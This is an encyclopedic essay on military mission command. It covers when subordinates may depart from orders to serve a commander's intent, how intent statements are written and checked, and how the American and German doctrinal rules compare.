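# Departing from orders under mission command

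## Mission command and its origins

Mission command is an approach to military command in which a superior gives subordinates a purpose and leaves them to decide how to achieve it. Sometimes the task in an order stops serving the order's purpose, and the subordinate has to choose between them. Armies have argued over this consequence of mission command for more than a century. *What Discord Follows* (Cohn, Margulies and Robinson, 2019) quotes an invented case that General Mark Milley described when he was chief of staff of the U.S. Army. In it, he tells a young officer to seize Hill 101 and says the purpose is to destroy the enemy, but the officer sees that the enemy is on Hill 102. Seizing Hill 101 would follow the order to the letter but leave the enemy untouched, and Milley thought the officer should put the purpose ahead of the task.

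The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". Its opposite is detailed command, in which orders prescribe how a subordinate does the task. Plischke (2016), a German officer who compares German and Norwegian practice in *Are OBL and Mission Command the same thing?*, calls that opposite "order-type tactics". He writes that the main question under mission command is what the aim is, while how, when and where matter much more under order-type tactics.

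The commander's intent and the mission order make the approach workable. The commander's intent briefly states an operation's purpose and its end state, the conditions the commander wants to exist when the operation is over. The U.S. Army wants it to fit in a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. A mission order states the required result and its purpose but leaves out the method. If Milley had given only the task, "seize Hill 101", the officer could not have known that Hill 102 mattered more.

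Deviation means changing or leaving an assigned task to serve the commander's intent. An officer sent to Hill 101 deviates if he goes to Hill 102 instead, but not if he picks his own route up Hill 101, since the mission order left the route to him. Sonnenberger (2015), another German officer, makes the same distinction in *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*. Choosing the method needs no special justification, but changing the task normally needs a "fundamental change of situation", meaning that the conditions on which the mission rested no longer exist. The American term for the subordinate's duty to act within the intent when orders no longer fit is disciplined initiative.

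### Why commanders delegate

Plans quickly become outdated in war. The enemy does something unexpected, a route becomes impassable, or units use up supplies faster than expected. Helmuth von Moltke, who ran the Prussian general staff from 1857 to 1888, held that no plan reaches with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. The subordinate on the spot often notices the change before headquarters does. Even if the subordinate reports it promptly, the opportunity to act may pass before a new order arrives.

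The growth of armies made these problems worse. Frederick the Great, king of Prussia in the eighteenth century, never led more than about 60,000 men in a single battle, by Sonnenberger's count, and he could follow the fighting from a hill. The conscript armies of the nineteenth century spread over too many roads for anyone to do that. Moltke also argued that a commander who keeps intervening takes over other people's work, ruins their effectiveness, and ends up with more tasks than he can do.

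These reasons are good, but they apply more strongly in some places than in others. Armies have hierarchies partly because, as Cohn and colleagues point out, the broad overview sometimes matters more than the view from the ground. The officer who leaves Hill 101 alone may not know that a neighbouring battalion is about to advance beneath it. Such harm to other units' plans is called desynchronisation, and letting people depart from orders always risks it.

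Better communications also weaken the case for departing from orders. Between the world wars, some German officers argued that radio had reduced the friction between levels of command, and with it the need for independence. Stahel (2025), in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, reports that the historian Marco Sigg found little independent action at the lower tactical levels of three German divisions in the Second World War. Sigg attributed this partly to improved communications and partly to senior officers who led from the front and so kept their subordinates close. The divisions were mostly defending on the Eastern Front in 1942 and 1943, so the finding may not apply to an attacking army. Still, it suggests that how much deviation an army needs depends on how much the superior can see and how quickly he can communicate with his subordinates.

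### From Jena to the German regulations

Histories of mission command usually begin on 14 October 1806, when Napoleon's forces crushed the Prussians at Jena and Auerstedt. At Jena, a Prussian infantry division halted within range of French skirmishers and formed line as if on a parade ground. On the French side, Marshal Ney pushed his troops into the line without orders. This had mixed results, because his leading units outran their neighbours, who had to fight their way up to relieve him.

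Prussia's defeat allowed the reformers Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau to create a general staff and a system of higher education for officers. Carl von Clausewitz, who belonged to the same circle, later supplied the theory in *On War*. He argued that war does not go according to plan because of chance, poor information and friction, his term for the many small obstacles that make simple things hard.

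The army's written rules followed slowly and at one point went backwards. The infantry regulations of 1812 recognised that a skirmisher is mostly on his own and needs judgement. The 1847 regulations were nearly twice as long and, in Sonnenberger's reading, regressed to prescribed, mechanical forms. In December 1858 the Prince Regent, the future William I, pushed more firmly for independence with an order that blamed superiors for stifling it in their subordinates by intervening too early. Prince Friedrich Karl, a corps commander who took William's order seriously, recorded a story from those years in which a general rebuked a staff officer for calmly carrying out an order, telling him that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey.

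Moltke turned this attitude into guidance. His *Instructions for Large Unit Commanders* (1869) advised commanders to order only what was absolutely necessary, and to make orders shorter and more general the higher the headquarters that issued them. An officer who waited for orders when none could arrive would be acting absurdly. The wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870–71 gave Prussian officers many occasions to use their judgement, with mixed results. In the war against France, corps misread the situation and started unplanned battles, and the high command came close to losing control. Plischke credits the Prussians with not punishing the initiative, and Moltke with the remedy of making the intent known to everyone so that independent decisions would serve it.

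The drill regulations of 1888 extended the principle to small units. A battalion commander was to give his companies missions and intervene directly only when a misunderstanding or mistake threatened to send the battle in the wrong direction. In a foreword, Emperor William II threatened to retire officers who restricted the latitude that the regulations deliberately left. The 1906 version went further. A subordinate who saw that events had overtaken an order was now obliged to change it or not obey it, to report what he had done, and to take full responsibility. The 1906 regulations also warned against officers who substituted a know-it-all manner for obedience.

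Some officers, known as the "normal-tacticians", opposed this and wanted binding standard procedures. They included the generals Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski. They feared that an infantry attack, already hard to coordinate, would break down if every junior leader improvised, and Stahel thinks the worry was reasonable. The name Auftragstaktik, roughly "mission tactics", came out of this dispute. Stahel dates its first appearance in print to the 1890s, while Sonnenberger traces it only from 1906. The theoretical dispute largely ended after German officers had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War.

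### The American doctrine

The U.S. Army's Field Service Regulations of 1905 contained similar ideas. They told commanders not to interfere in matters that belonged to their subordinates. If an order would take long to arrive, or if the commander could not foresee the circumstances, he was to stress the objective and leave the means open. The 1941 edition, known as FM 100-5, added that inaction and neglected opportunities deserve more severe censure than an error of judgement. The German regulations of 1906 contain almost the same sentence, which suggests borrowing.

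But American officers had their own models. In April 1864, more than twenty years before the German regulations of 1888, Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman, instructing him to break up Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's war resources as far inland as he could reach. Grant declined to set a plan of campaign and asked Sherman to send him one. Sherman replied six days later, restating the purpose in his own words and promising not to let side issues draw him away from it.

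The U.S. Army was late to imitate the Germans explicitly. Commentators linked the emphasis on mission orders in the 1982 and 1986 editions of FM 100-5 to Auftragstaktik, although Nelsen, in *Auftragstaktik*, objected that the German concept meant far more than a style of order. "Mission command" then became the title of a manual, and the Army's *Mission Command* (2012) replaced a field manual that was less than a year old. POGO's *How to Develop for Mission Command* quotes the definition from that period, under which mission command was the commander's whole exercise of authority and direction, using mission orders to enable disciplined initiative.

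The term "mission command" became too broad, covering a philosophy, a staff function and a set of computer systems, as Stenson and Crisco (2019) explain in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*. The 2019 edition of the doctrine brought back "command and control" as the name for the general activity and made mission command the army's approach to it. The new definition ends with "appropriate to the situation", which leaves room for tight control where an operation needs it.

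### Where historians disagree

The American manual traces mission command in a straight line from defeat at Jena, through reform under Scharnhorst and Gneisenau and refinement under Moltke, to codification in 1888. It misdates Jena to 1809 and calls the Franco-Prussian War "Franco-Russian", and the line of descent is less certain than the manual suggests. The standard study of the origins is by the German historian Stephan Leistenschneider. Plischke concludes from it that mission command has its root in the reforms after 1806, while Stahel concludes that those reforms were only an intellectual starting point and that the real genesis was the order of 1858. Robert Citino, an American historian of the German army, goes back much further and describes one unbroken tradition from the seventeenth century to 1945. Many German officers also look to an earlier origin and credit Frederick the Great,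 but Plischke calls this a historical error because Frederick inclined towards strict obedience.

The disagreement over dates matters less than the one over how far German officers ever put their regulations into practice. Stahel concludes that there was no golden age of mission command. At the lower levels, deviation from orders was rare, and a German training document of 1944 put it at 5 per cent. At the higher levels, Sigg found the opposite problem, with ambitious generals claiming freedom of action even when it contradicted the intent of their orders. Lythgoe (2020), in *Beyond Auftragstaktik*, similarly faults American critics for measuring their own army against an imagined German one in which everybody improvised. He points out that Moltke, who distrusted long plans, also thought it a serious matter to abandon a settled plan without the most pressing necessity.

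Armies have adopted different versions of mission command. In Germany today, according to Plischke, a subordinate may leave a mission undone if he assumes that his superior would not have given it in the circumstances. In Australia, mission command operates within the duty to follow lawful orders, and The Forge's *Mission Command Unfinished Business* finds no leeway to vary or ignore them. The German tradition is therefore a limited guide to what a particular officer may do, which depends on the rules of that officer's own army.

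### Deviation, refusal and dissent

The officer who goes to Hill 102 departs from the wording of an order but stays loyal to the person who gave it. Two other acts are also called disobedience, and the arguments for any one of the three do not apply to the other two.

A subordinate must refuse an unlawful order, such as an order to kill prisoners, even when obeying it would serve the commander's intent. German law requires soldiers to disobey an order if carrying it out would be a criminal offence. Sonnenberger leaves such cases out of his study because they are a matter of law, not initiative. Commanders also remain responsible when they delegate. The Lieber Institute's *Mission Command Responsibility*, an essay on the law of war, criticises a report for invoking mission command in a way that risked shielding commanders from legal responsibility.

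An officer who dissents on moral or political grounds objects to a lawful order that may well achieve its purpose, either because it violates his conscience or because he thinks the policy behind it is wrong. In "When Not to Obey Orders", Andrew Milburn tried to extend mission command to this kind of refusal. He argued that an officer who traces the intent behind his orders up the chain of command will sometimes have to work out the higher purpose for himself, and may end up redefining the mission. Cohn and colleagues accept that officers keep some moral agency, but they reject Milburn's extension because an officer who redefines an aim set by elected civilians is deciding what the national interest is, which voters never chose him to do.

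They are right, and a question Sonnenberger puts to commanders in the field helps show why: would the superior have given the same mission had he known how the situation would develop? On Hill 101 the answer is plainly no, so the officer who deviates is doing what his commander would want. A government that knows the facts and still wants the operation would answer yes. An officer who refuses is then working against its intent, so he can't justify his refusal by mission command, though he may have good moral reasons for it.

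In practice, initiative and moral refusal can overlap. A companion manual to the American doctrine of 2012 gave, in a single sentence, three grounds for deviating from orders: that they are unlawful, that they risk soldiers' lives, or that they no longer fit the situation. The second is hard to classify. When an attack can now achieve nothing except casualties far out of proportion to its value, Sonnenberger counts calling it off as initiative, a logical extension of the fundamental change of situation, though he concedes that no doctrine codifies it. Cohn and colleagues place an officer's duty to protect subordinates from needless danger among the moral arguments. The same decision can be either initiative or moral refusal, depending on whether the officer believes that his commander, knowing the cost, would still want the attack.

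## How commanders set the room for judgement

An officer can judge what his commander would want only if the commander has told him enough. Before an operation, the commander writes an intent, gives each unit a task and a reason for it, keeps some decisions for himself and sets how the units will coordinate. He then asks his subordinates to explain the plan back to him. These preparations largely determine how much a subordinate can later change without asking.

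### Writing the intent

Staff officers write most of an order, but the commander should write the intent personally. Field Marshal William Slim, who led the British Fourteenth Army in Burma in the Second World War, recalled that he drafted only the intention in the dozens of operation orders that went out in his name. It was usually the shortest paragraph and, he thought, always the most important. The U.S. Army also asks commanders to deliver the intent face to face when they can, so that subordinates can clear up doubtful points immediately.

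An American commander's intent may have three parts. The purpose goes beyond the reason in the unit's own mission statement and explains how the operation serves the headquarters above. Key tasks are what the force as a whole must do, such as controlling a piece of ground. The commander gives a purpose for each, so that subordinates can fall back on these tasks if the plan stops working. The end state describes how the force should stand in relation to the enemy, the terrain and the civilian population.

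There is less agreement on whether the intent should also describe the method. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, cites Australian doctrine from 2024 under which mission command is impossible without a commander's intent. It also notes that people often describe the intent as how the commander means to reach the end state. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* says the purpose is the lasting part of the intent, because tasks may change as the situation develops, but it lets the commander add his method as planning goes on. Method is the riskiest thing to add because it can take away the freedom the intent is meant to give.

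Intent statements also tend to get long. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 of them, the longest of which was 484 words. Dotterer's *Commander's Intent* reports that observers at an American training centre in Germany saw some company commanders copy everything in the intents of the two headquarters above them, and others try to cover several conflicting missions at once. Dotterer advised company commanders to ask their superior which mission mattered most, and then to complete the sentence "If we do nothing else during tomorrow's mission, we must...".

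The Modern War Institute's *The Commander's Path to Victory*, which draws on a study of special operations teams, recommends reducing the future to one critical action and the reason for it. A bare task such as "seize Hill 101" would make an intent shorter but leave out the reason.

### An intent statement rewritten

A brigade commander at the U.S. Army's National Training Center in California wrote an intent statement that shows how commanders can slip from stating a purpose into prescribing a method. He began with the purpose, to protect the corps' rear while more friendly forces built up. The brigade would do this by attacking westward and destroying the leading battalion of an enemy regiment.

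Most of the statement then specified how each unit would fight. A light infantry battalion would infiltrate to Hill 780 and block the corridor to its south. Artillery, aircraft and mines would force the enemy's main body into the southern approach, where a task force would pin it down and destroy it with an enveloping attack. Only the last sentence gave the end state, in which the enemy battalion was destroyed, the brigade controlled two passes called Brown and Debman, and its units were ready to defend against the enemy regiments that followed.

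With the method taken out, the same intent might read:

> We are protecting the corps' rear while more forces arrive. When we finish, we will have destroyed the enemy's leading battalion, we will hold Brown and Debman passes, and we will be ready to fight the regiments that follow.

The order would still include Hill 780 and the enveloping attack, but it would give a reason for each task. The infantry's task might become "secure Hill 780 in order to keep the enemy out of the southern corridor".

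Suppose the enemy battalion then takes a northern route. Under the original statement, the infantry commander can choose how to reach the hill and where to put his men on it, but if he leaves it, he fails to carry out the intent as written, even with no enemy in the corridor to block. Under the shorter version, he can see that holding the hill no longer serves a purpose. He could propose moving to cover one of the passes or, if he met the doctrine's tests for leaving an order, simply go. The task force commander also gains freedom, since he could wait for the enemy at the passes instead of enveloping it.

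The shorter version still rules out some actions. If the task force routs the enemy battalion but chases the survivors so far west that the brigade can't hold the passes, the task force commander has gone outside the intent, even if the chase succeeds.

Later in the same exercise, a battalion commander asked the brigade commander to clarify his mission. Somewhat frustrated, the brigade commander told him to take care of one particular thing, because otherwise the task force could not get through. This was arguably a better statement of intent than the one he had laboured over, because it gave a priority and the reason for it.

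### Tasks, limits and reserved decisions

A mission order uses the U.S. Army's ordinary five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. It differs from other orders in how the commander fills them in. He tells each unit who is to do what, when, where and why, with most emphasis on the why. He leaves out anything the unit's standing procedures already cover and includes only essential coordinating instructions.

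Some of those instructions are marks on a map, such as checkpoints and phase lines, which units use to control and report their progress. These marks restrict movement, but they also make it easier to depart from the plan safely. A company commander who has left his route can tell his neighbour where he is by naming the checkpoint he has reached. The U.S. Army therefore advises commanders to draw enough marks to give units a shared reference, without restricting movement too tightly within each unit's area.

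The commander also identifies the decisions that he alone may take. A brigade commander might, for example, keep for himself the decision to commit the brigade's reserve. A battalion commander who thinks he needs the reserve can then ask for it, but he cannot commit it himself, even if he believes the intent requires it. Keeping such decisions lets the commander weigh one unit's needs against another's. But subordinates must wait for his answer, so a commander who keeps too many decisions brings back the delays that delegation was meant to avoid.

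American commanders are responsible for matching a subordinate's tasks to the information, troops, materiel and time he has, because freedom to decide is of little use without the means to act. They should also deal with as much of the risk as they can, including ethical risk, before passing a decision down. For example, an officer attacking a strongly held village shouldn't have to guess what losses his commander would accept if the commander could have told him the day before.

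### Choosing a level of control

The U.S. Army's starting point is that subordinates should have as much freedom as the acceptable risk allows. To decide how much that is, a commander first considers the mission, the enemy, the terrain and weather, his own troops and support, the time available and the civilian population. The 2019 doctrine then lists ten further considerations:

- the enemy's disposition and capabilities
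- how closely units must synchronise and integrate their actions
- constraints from higher headquarters
- the level of risk
- legal and ethical ambiguity
- the rules of engagement
- the unit's cohesion
- its training
- the level of trust
- the level of shared understanding

The list has no weights or scoring method, so two competent commanders could reach opposite answers from it, and one who prefers tight control will usually find an item that supports it. The Army calls the choice of how much control to keep part of the art of command, and expects commanders to keep revising it during the operation.

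The last four items also depend partly on what the commander has done. A poorly trained company needs closer control, but it won't learn to work without that control if its officers never get to practise using their own judgement. The Army therefore wants commanders to use mission orders in training, where mistakes do less harm, and to step in only to prevent a serious problem.

An air assault, in which helicopters carry infantry to their objective, calls for tight control during the flight and landing. The helicopters have to arrive in the right order, and friendly artillery has to stop firing on the landing zone before they arrive. A company commander who decided on his own to land somewhere else might put his men under that artillery fire. Crossing a river under threat of attack also calls for tight control, because many units share a few bridges or rafts, and a unit that arrives early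 or halts on the far bank holds up everyone behind it.

In a pursuit, by contrast, the retreating enemy offers chances that may soon disappear, and the pursuing units depend less on one another's timing. A commander who insists on detailed synchronisation may lose more than he would from a few uncoordinated moves. Both kinds of control can also occur in one operation. In an air assault, the flight needs a much more detailed plan than the infantry do once they are on the ground. Alberts, Conley and colleagues go further in *C2 by Design*, a handbook from the Institute for Defense Analyses. They argue that every approach to an operation should have its own approach to command, which may have to change when circumstances do.

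Commanders can also loosen control too much. Moshe Dayan, Israel's chief of staff during the 1956 Sinai campaign, described orders that gave a unit a target, a route and 48 hours, and told its commander not to signal for more men or vehicles. During the campaign, one brigade looked on while two others fought to take an objective. Dayan later accepted that giving his brigades so much independence without strong control had left their movements uncoordinated.

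### Checking that subordinates have understood

Commanders commonly check subordinates' understanding with a confirmation briefing. As *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) describes it, subordinates restate the mission and intent in their own words and explain how they plan to carry out their tasks. The commander can then correct misunderstandings before anyone acts on them. The Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose* adds that the briefing reveals gaps in the commander's own plan and shows how the units' missions depend on one another.

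Crissman (2022), in *I Don't Know What I've Said*, links the confirmation briefing to a further step, the backbrief, which helps clarify each person's part in the plan. Backbriefs are quick, and units can rely on them too much. *Types of Rehearsals*, from an older U.S. Army newsletter, reports that 38 per cent of task forces at the Army's combat training centres used them as their only rehearsal. It recommends that units also physically act out the plan, which reveals more problems.

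Giving everyone the same map on a screen doesn't ensure that subordinates understand their commander's intent. *Kinetic and Cyber* (2015) describes command experiments in which commanders often assumed that it did. The subordinates could see where the units were but could not tell from that what the commander wanted.

Even a good confirmation briefing shows only that a subordinate understands the plan, but the commander's intent matters most after the plan has gone wrong.

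### How often subordinates read the intent correctly

In *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (2000), Lawrence Shattuck of West Point and David Woods of Ohio State University tested what happens at that point. They studied four active-duty U.S. Army battalions, each with four company commanders. The battalion commanders received a brigade order to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack. They had a week to write their own orders, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write theirs and brief them back. They thought they were practising writing orders and did not know the study was about intent.

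An investigator then wrote two surprises for each battalion. In one, a company could no longer complete its task but could still achieve what the battalion commander ultimately wanted. In the other, the company succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. The researchers judged that the intent statements contained enough information to guide the company commanders in both cases.

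Each battalion commander first explained how he expected his company commanders to respond. The company commanders then reasoned aloud on video about what they would do. The battalion commander watched the recordings and judged whether the responses matched his intent. Former battalion commanders also watched and commented as neutral observers.

Sixteen company commanders each faced two surprises, which produced 32 responses. The battalion commanders accepted 17, or 53 per cent. Shattuck and Woods then excluded three that matched only by luck, because the company commanders had misread the situation and happened to stay where they were. They excluded another three that differed substantially from what the battalion commander had expected, but which he had accepted because the officer was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches out of 32, or 34 per cent.

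The company commanders whose responses matched began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and the procedures in the battalion's order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who failed generally didn't mention the intent at all. One planned a move he had no time to complete. A few waited for more information before acting, and others overlooked what they already knew about the enemy. Some kept to their assigned task even when an event nearby threatened the whole battalion's purpose.

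Shattuck and Woods partly blame the intent statements. Commanders at the time learned to include purpose, method and end state, and the method sections in the study were often very specific. If something unforeseen blocks the path a method lays out, the method no longer helps, but an officer who knows the end state can still look for another way. The words are also harder to interpret by then, because the commander wrote them with a different situation in mind.

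The 34 per cent figure is probably too low. Leaving out the three lucky matches makes sense, because those officers had not understood the situation, but leaving out the other three is more doubtful. Under mission command, subordinates are expected to achieve the commander's purpose, and the U.S. Army holds that agreement on the outcome matters more than agreement on how to reach it. If a battalion commander was satisfied with a different solution, it seems fair to count it as a success. That would raise the figure to 14 out of 32, or 44 per cent, which is still poor for officers who had briefed their plans back to the commander.

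The study was also small. Even if all 32 responses were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 52 per cent, and they weren't fully independent, because each officer gave two responses and groups of four shared a battalion commander. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months. Longer service showed no clear benefit, but sixteen people are too few to rule one out. The scoring measured agreement with the battalion commander and did not test whether his solution would have worked better against a real enemy. The habits of the successful officers may also be signs of general competence, in which case teaching others to mention the intent would not by itself improve their decisions.

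Shattuck and Woods suggested that commanders check understanding by placing the intent in hypothetical situations. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tested a training method of this kind. They distinguished explicit intent, the words in the order, from implicit intent, the expectations and limits that the commander leaves unsaid. To bring out the implicit intent, a leader describes a situation and asks "what if?" The subordinates answer and explain their reasoning, and the leader compares it with his own. In interviews beforehand, the researchers noticed that many commanders asked one such question after another and barely discussed why an answer was right or wrong.

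The trial involved 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Each team discussed one tactical and one social scenario for 45 to 75 minutes. Afterwards, 70 per cent of participants said they had learned something about their leader's intent, and subordinates' answers to a questionnaire matched their leader's more closely than before.

The result is encouraging but weak. Orvis and colleagues had no comparison group, so any hour-long conversation might have helped. The researchers picked some of the leaders at random from the participants that day, so those leaders' teams were not learning the intent of a commander they actually served. The questionnaire also came straight after the discussion, and no team then had to act on its leader's intent when a plan failed. A better test would give the "what if" training to half of a group of battalions and then put all of them through Shattuck and Woods's two surprises.

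## When doctrine lets a subordinate depart from an order

An officer who understands the intent still needs to know when he may follow it instead of his orders. The American and German armies each have a written rule on this. The two rules agree on most points but set different thresholds, and neither settles every situation an officer is likely to meet.

### The American rule

Under its 2019 manual, the U.S. Army expects subordinates to follow their orders and keep to the plan until they realise that neither suits the situation any more. That can happen because the enemy does something unforeseen, a new or more serious threat appears, or a "golden opportunity" offers a better chance of success than the original plan. The subordinate then acts on his own initiative to achieve the commander's intent, and reports the new situation when he can.

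Under the rule, an officer has to carry out the plan as long as it fits the situation, even if he dislikes it. Opportunities complicate this, because a better chance may turn up while the plan is still working well.

Subordinates are "required, not just permitted" to use initiative when they have no orders, when their orders no longer apply, or when an opportunity or threat arises. The officer who stays on Hill 101 while the enemy digs in on Hill 102 has therefore failed, even though he carried out his task exactly. Plischke describes the same burden in the German army, where an officer with this freedom may have to justify doing nothing as well as departing from his orders.

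Before acting, an American subordinate considers at least two things: whether the action will further the higher commander's intent, and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of desynchronising the overall operation. (Urgency, which the Army treats as the main consideration, decides whether he should try to reach his commander first.)

Desynchronisation is usually the harder of these to judge, because the officer must weigh a benefit he can see against a harm he can partly only guess at. A good mission order reduces the guesswork. If the order includes a neighbouring company's plan to pass below Hill 101 once the hill is secure, the officer knows whom he would endanger by leaving, without having to call anyone.

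The intent also limits how far a subordinate may depart from an order. He may replace his task, but the new task must serve the same purpose and end state.

### The German rule

In the German army, a subordinate normally needs a fundamental change of situation before he can leave his mission. As Sonnenberger explains the rule, three things must be true at once:

- The conditions or assumptions on which the mission rested no longer exist.
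- The subordinate has to act quickly, and he can't reach his superior or can't wait for a decision.
- What he does instead serves his superior's intent.

He must then report the deviation as soon as possible, and he answers for it personally.

In the California exercise, the brigade commander sent the infantry commander to Hill 780 on the assumption that the enemy might use the corridor below it. If the enemy takes the northern route, that assumption has failed. But the infantry commander still has to ask for new orders if the enemy is hours away and the radio works. If the radio is dead and the enemy will soon reach an undefended pass, he may move to cover the pass. He may not go after a supply column instead, because that would not protect the corps' rear.

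According to Plischke, German leaders learn to ask two questions in such a situation. The first is the counterfactual test: would my superior have given me this order if he had known what I know now? The second is: how can I help my superior achieve his intent? An officer who asks only the first may correctly conclude that Hill 780 no longer matters but not know where to go instead, while asking the second gives him a new task.

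Plischke describes 22 German map exercises from the 1930s that survived among one officer's training papers. In 18 of them, the participants at some point had to check whether their order still held and, if it did not, say what new order they would give themselves. This suggests that at least some instructors treated deviation as a routine skill, though one officer's papers can't show how the whole army trained. Today the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, trains officers for posts at least one level above their own so that they can understand their superior's reasoning.

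The counterfactual test has a weakness. The subordinate must judge what his superior would order if he knew what the subordinate knows, but the subordinate may not know what the superior already knows. The brigade commander might learn that the enemy has gone north and still want Hill 780 held, because he has heard that a second battalion is coming up from the south. The infantry commander would then get the test wrong through no fault of his own. German manuals between the wars partly guarded against this by requiring a subordinate who changed his mission to act "within the framework of the whole". American doctrine does so more explicitly by having the officer weigh desynchronisation, which makes him think about the units he can't see.

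The test can also apply after a superior has said no. Sonnenberger recounts the trial of a German general who had withdrawn his troops in the Crimea in December 1941, after his superior had refused him permission. The general's lawyer argued that the case turned on three questions:

- What was the situation when the superior refused?
- How had it changed by the time the general acted?
- Could the general assume that his own decision fitted his superior's overall plan?

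On this view, a superior's refusal is based on certain facts and holds until those facts change. An officer is not justified in acting against it merely because he thinks it was wrong.

### How the German wording changed

The 1906 regulations applied both when events had overtaken an order and when the officer who issued it could not properly direct its execution. The 1921 manual that replaced them kept the idea and explained it at greater length, but dropped the warning against arbitrary decisions. Sonnenberger suggests that the First World War may have produced fewer of the unruly generals who caused trouble in 1870.

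The German army repeated the warning in its 1933 manual, *Truppenführung* ("Troop Leadership"): "Autonomy may not become arbitrariness." A leader had to make a new decision if his mission no longer gave him a sufficient basis for action, or if events had overtaken it. Anyone who changed a mission or failed to accomplish it had to report this and was solely responsible for the results. The 1921 manual had made the officer responsible but had not spelled out the duty to report. Sonnenberger links the addition to the spread of radio. A report is more useful if it arrives while the commander can still adjust what other units are doing.

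*Truppenführung* also required an officer not to depart from his own decisions without a grave reason, although clinging to them could also be a mistake. This matters for an officer who has just departed from his orders because, without a superior's plan to follow, he could easily change course again at the next bad news.

The word Auftragstaktik does not appear in the manual. Rickard notes in the *Canadian Army Journal* that German officers generally spoke of the "independence of the subordinate commander".

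American accounts have described the German rule both too strictly and too loosely. The Military Intelligence Service's *German Tactical Doctrine* (1942), a wartime summary for American readers, allowed an officer to change his mission only when unavoidable or unpredictable events had made it impossible to carry out. He then had to choose a substitute mission that helped the general plan and notify his superior at once. These duties match those in *Truppenführung*, but the threshold for changing the mission is much higher. Under the 1942 summary, the officer in the Hill 101 example would have to keep his mission because he could still seize the hill, even though doing so would be pointless.

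The US Army's *ADRP 6-0* (2012) described German leaders as duty-bound to do whatever the situation required, "as they personally saw it". This makes the German rule sound looser than it was, even though the same passage describes achieving the broader purpose of a task as the central idea. The German regulations of 1906 and 1933 both warned officers against treating their personal view as sufficient.

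### Sonnenberger's three categories

Sonnenberger sorts initiative into three categories, according to how far an officer moves away from his orders:

- **Choosing the method.** The officer carries out his mission in his own way. No special conditions apply.
- **Changing the mission.** The officer leaves his mission but stays within his superior's intent. This requires a fundamental change of situation.
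- **Going beyond the intent.** The officer relies on his own professional assessment of the battle. No German regulation fully sets out when he may do this.

It can be unclear whether a subordinate is choosing a method or changing the mission. In the German defences of 1917 and 1918, small units often counterattacked without waiting for orders. Sonnenberger finds it debatable whether they were defending in their own way or departing from their orders. The answer depends on how much the defensive plan already included. A commander can therefore avoid some of these arguments by writing a broader mission. If he orders a company to "hold the ridge, counterattacking at your discretion", its commander can leave his trenches without a fundamental change in the situation.

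An officer might go beyond his superior's intent to seize an opportunity so extraordinary that the superior never imagined it when writing the intent. He might also do so to call off an attack that is hopeless or would leave his unit unable to fight as an organised body. Even then, Sonnenberger allows it only if the officer has to act quickly and cannot consult his superior.

Suppose a brigade commander orders a battalion to delay an enemy division for one day so that the rest of the brigade can dig in. The battalion then discovers that the division's headquarters is almost unguarded. Capturing it might stop the attack, but that was not part of the commander's intent, and the battalion would have to abandon its delaying position to attempt the capture.

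This reasoning resembles the ordinary counterfactual test, but the officer asks whether his superior would have had the same intent, not whether he would have given the same mission. A wrong answer has worse consequences here. Neighbours who know the intent have some chance of guessing what an officer is trying to do if he changes only his mission, but they have no basis for guessing if he departs from the intent as well. He also has to work out a wish that his superior never expressed. The company commanders in Shattuck and Woods's study often misjudged their superior's wishes even with a written intent to guide them.

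Armies therefore have good reason not to write a general permission to go beyond the intent. Without one, an officer who goes beyond the intent can't know beforehand whether his superiors will accept what he does. Sonnenberger complains that people tend to judge deviations by their success, and argues that an army should set the acceptable limits in advance. His third category doesn't meet that standard, since it leaves the officer with little more than his professional judgement.

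American officers have less room here. Sonnenberger thought the 2012 doctrine did not include this category but was abstract enough to allow it. That reading is harder to support under the U.S. Army's 2019 manual, in which the commander's intent defines the limits of initiative. The manual's rules on disciplined initiative also leave out one of the 2012 grounds for deviating from an order, that it risks soldiers' lives. An American officer who wants to call off a hopeless attack without orders would do best to argue that his commander's intent depends on keeping the unit able to fight.

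### Comparing the rules

The main differences lie in what has to happen before a subordinate may leave his orders:

| Doctrine | When a subordinate may depart from an order | What limits him |
|---|---|---|
| German army, 1933 | His mission no longer gives a sufficient basis for action, or events have overtaken it | The framework of the whole operation |
| German army today | The conditions behind his mission no longer exist, and he cannot ask or wait | His superior's intent |
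| U.S. Army | His orders no longer suit the situation, or a better opportunity appears | The intent and the risk of desynchronisation |
| U.S. Marine Corps | Something unforeseen happens | The commander's intent |
| U.S. Air Force | His orders no longer fit, or an unforeseen threat or opportunity arises | A shared understanding of the objectives, the desired effects and the intent |

Marines write intent statements in large part so that subordinates can depart from the plan. Dotterer quotes their main doctrinal manual, *Warfighting*, which says the intent lets subordinates use their judgement and "depart from the original plan". The Marine Corps Association's *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent* applies this to a subordinate who realises that his mission will accomplish nothing or may even ensure disaster. He should go back to the intent and work from there. That would let the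 officer on Hill 101 depart from his order, since his mission is pointless but not impossible.

The U.S. Air Force describes disciplined initiative as the "proactive application of inventiveness and creativity" when orders no longer fit or when unforeseen threats or opportunities arise. Like the Army, it includes opportunities as well as threats. The German formula fits threats better, because a new threat often invalidates an assumption behind the mission, while a new opportunity may leave them all intact.

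Legal penalties aside, the armies also divide responsibility differently. In the German army, *Truppenführung* placed it solely on the officer who changed his mission, which gave him more reason than an American subordinate to be sure before he acted. In the U.S. Army, subordinates are accountable to their commander for how they use the authority he delegates, but he remains solely responsible for what they do with it. He therefore has more reason than a German commander to worry about his subordinates' initiative.

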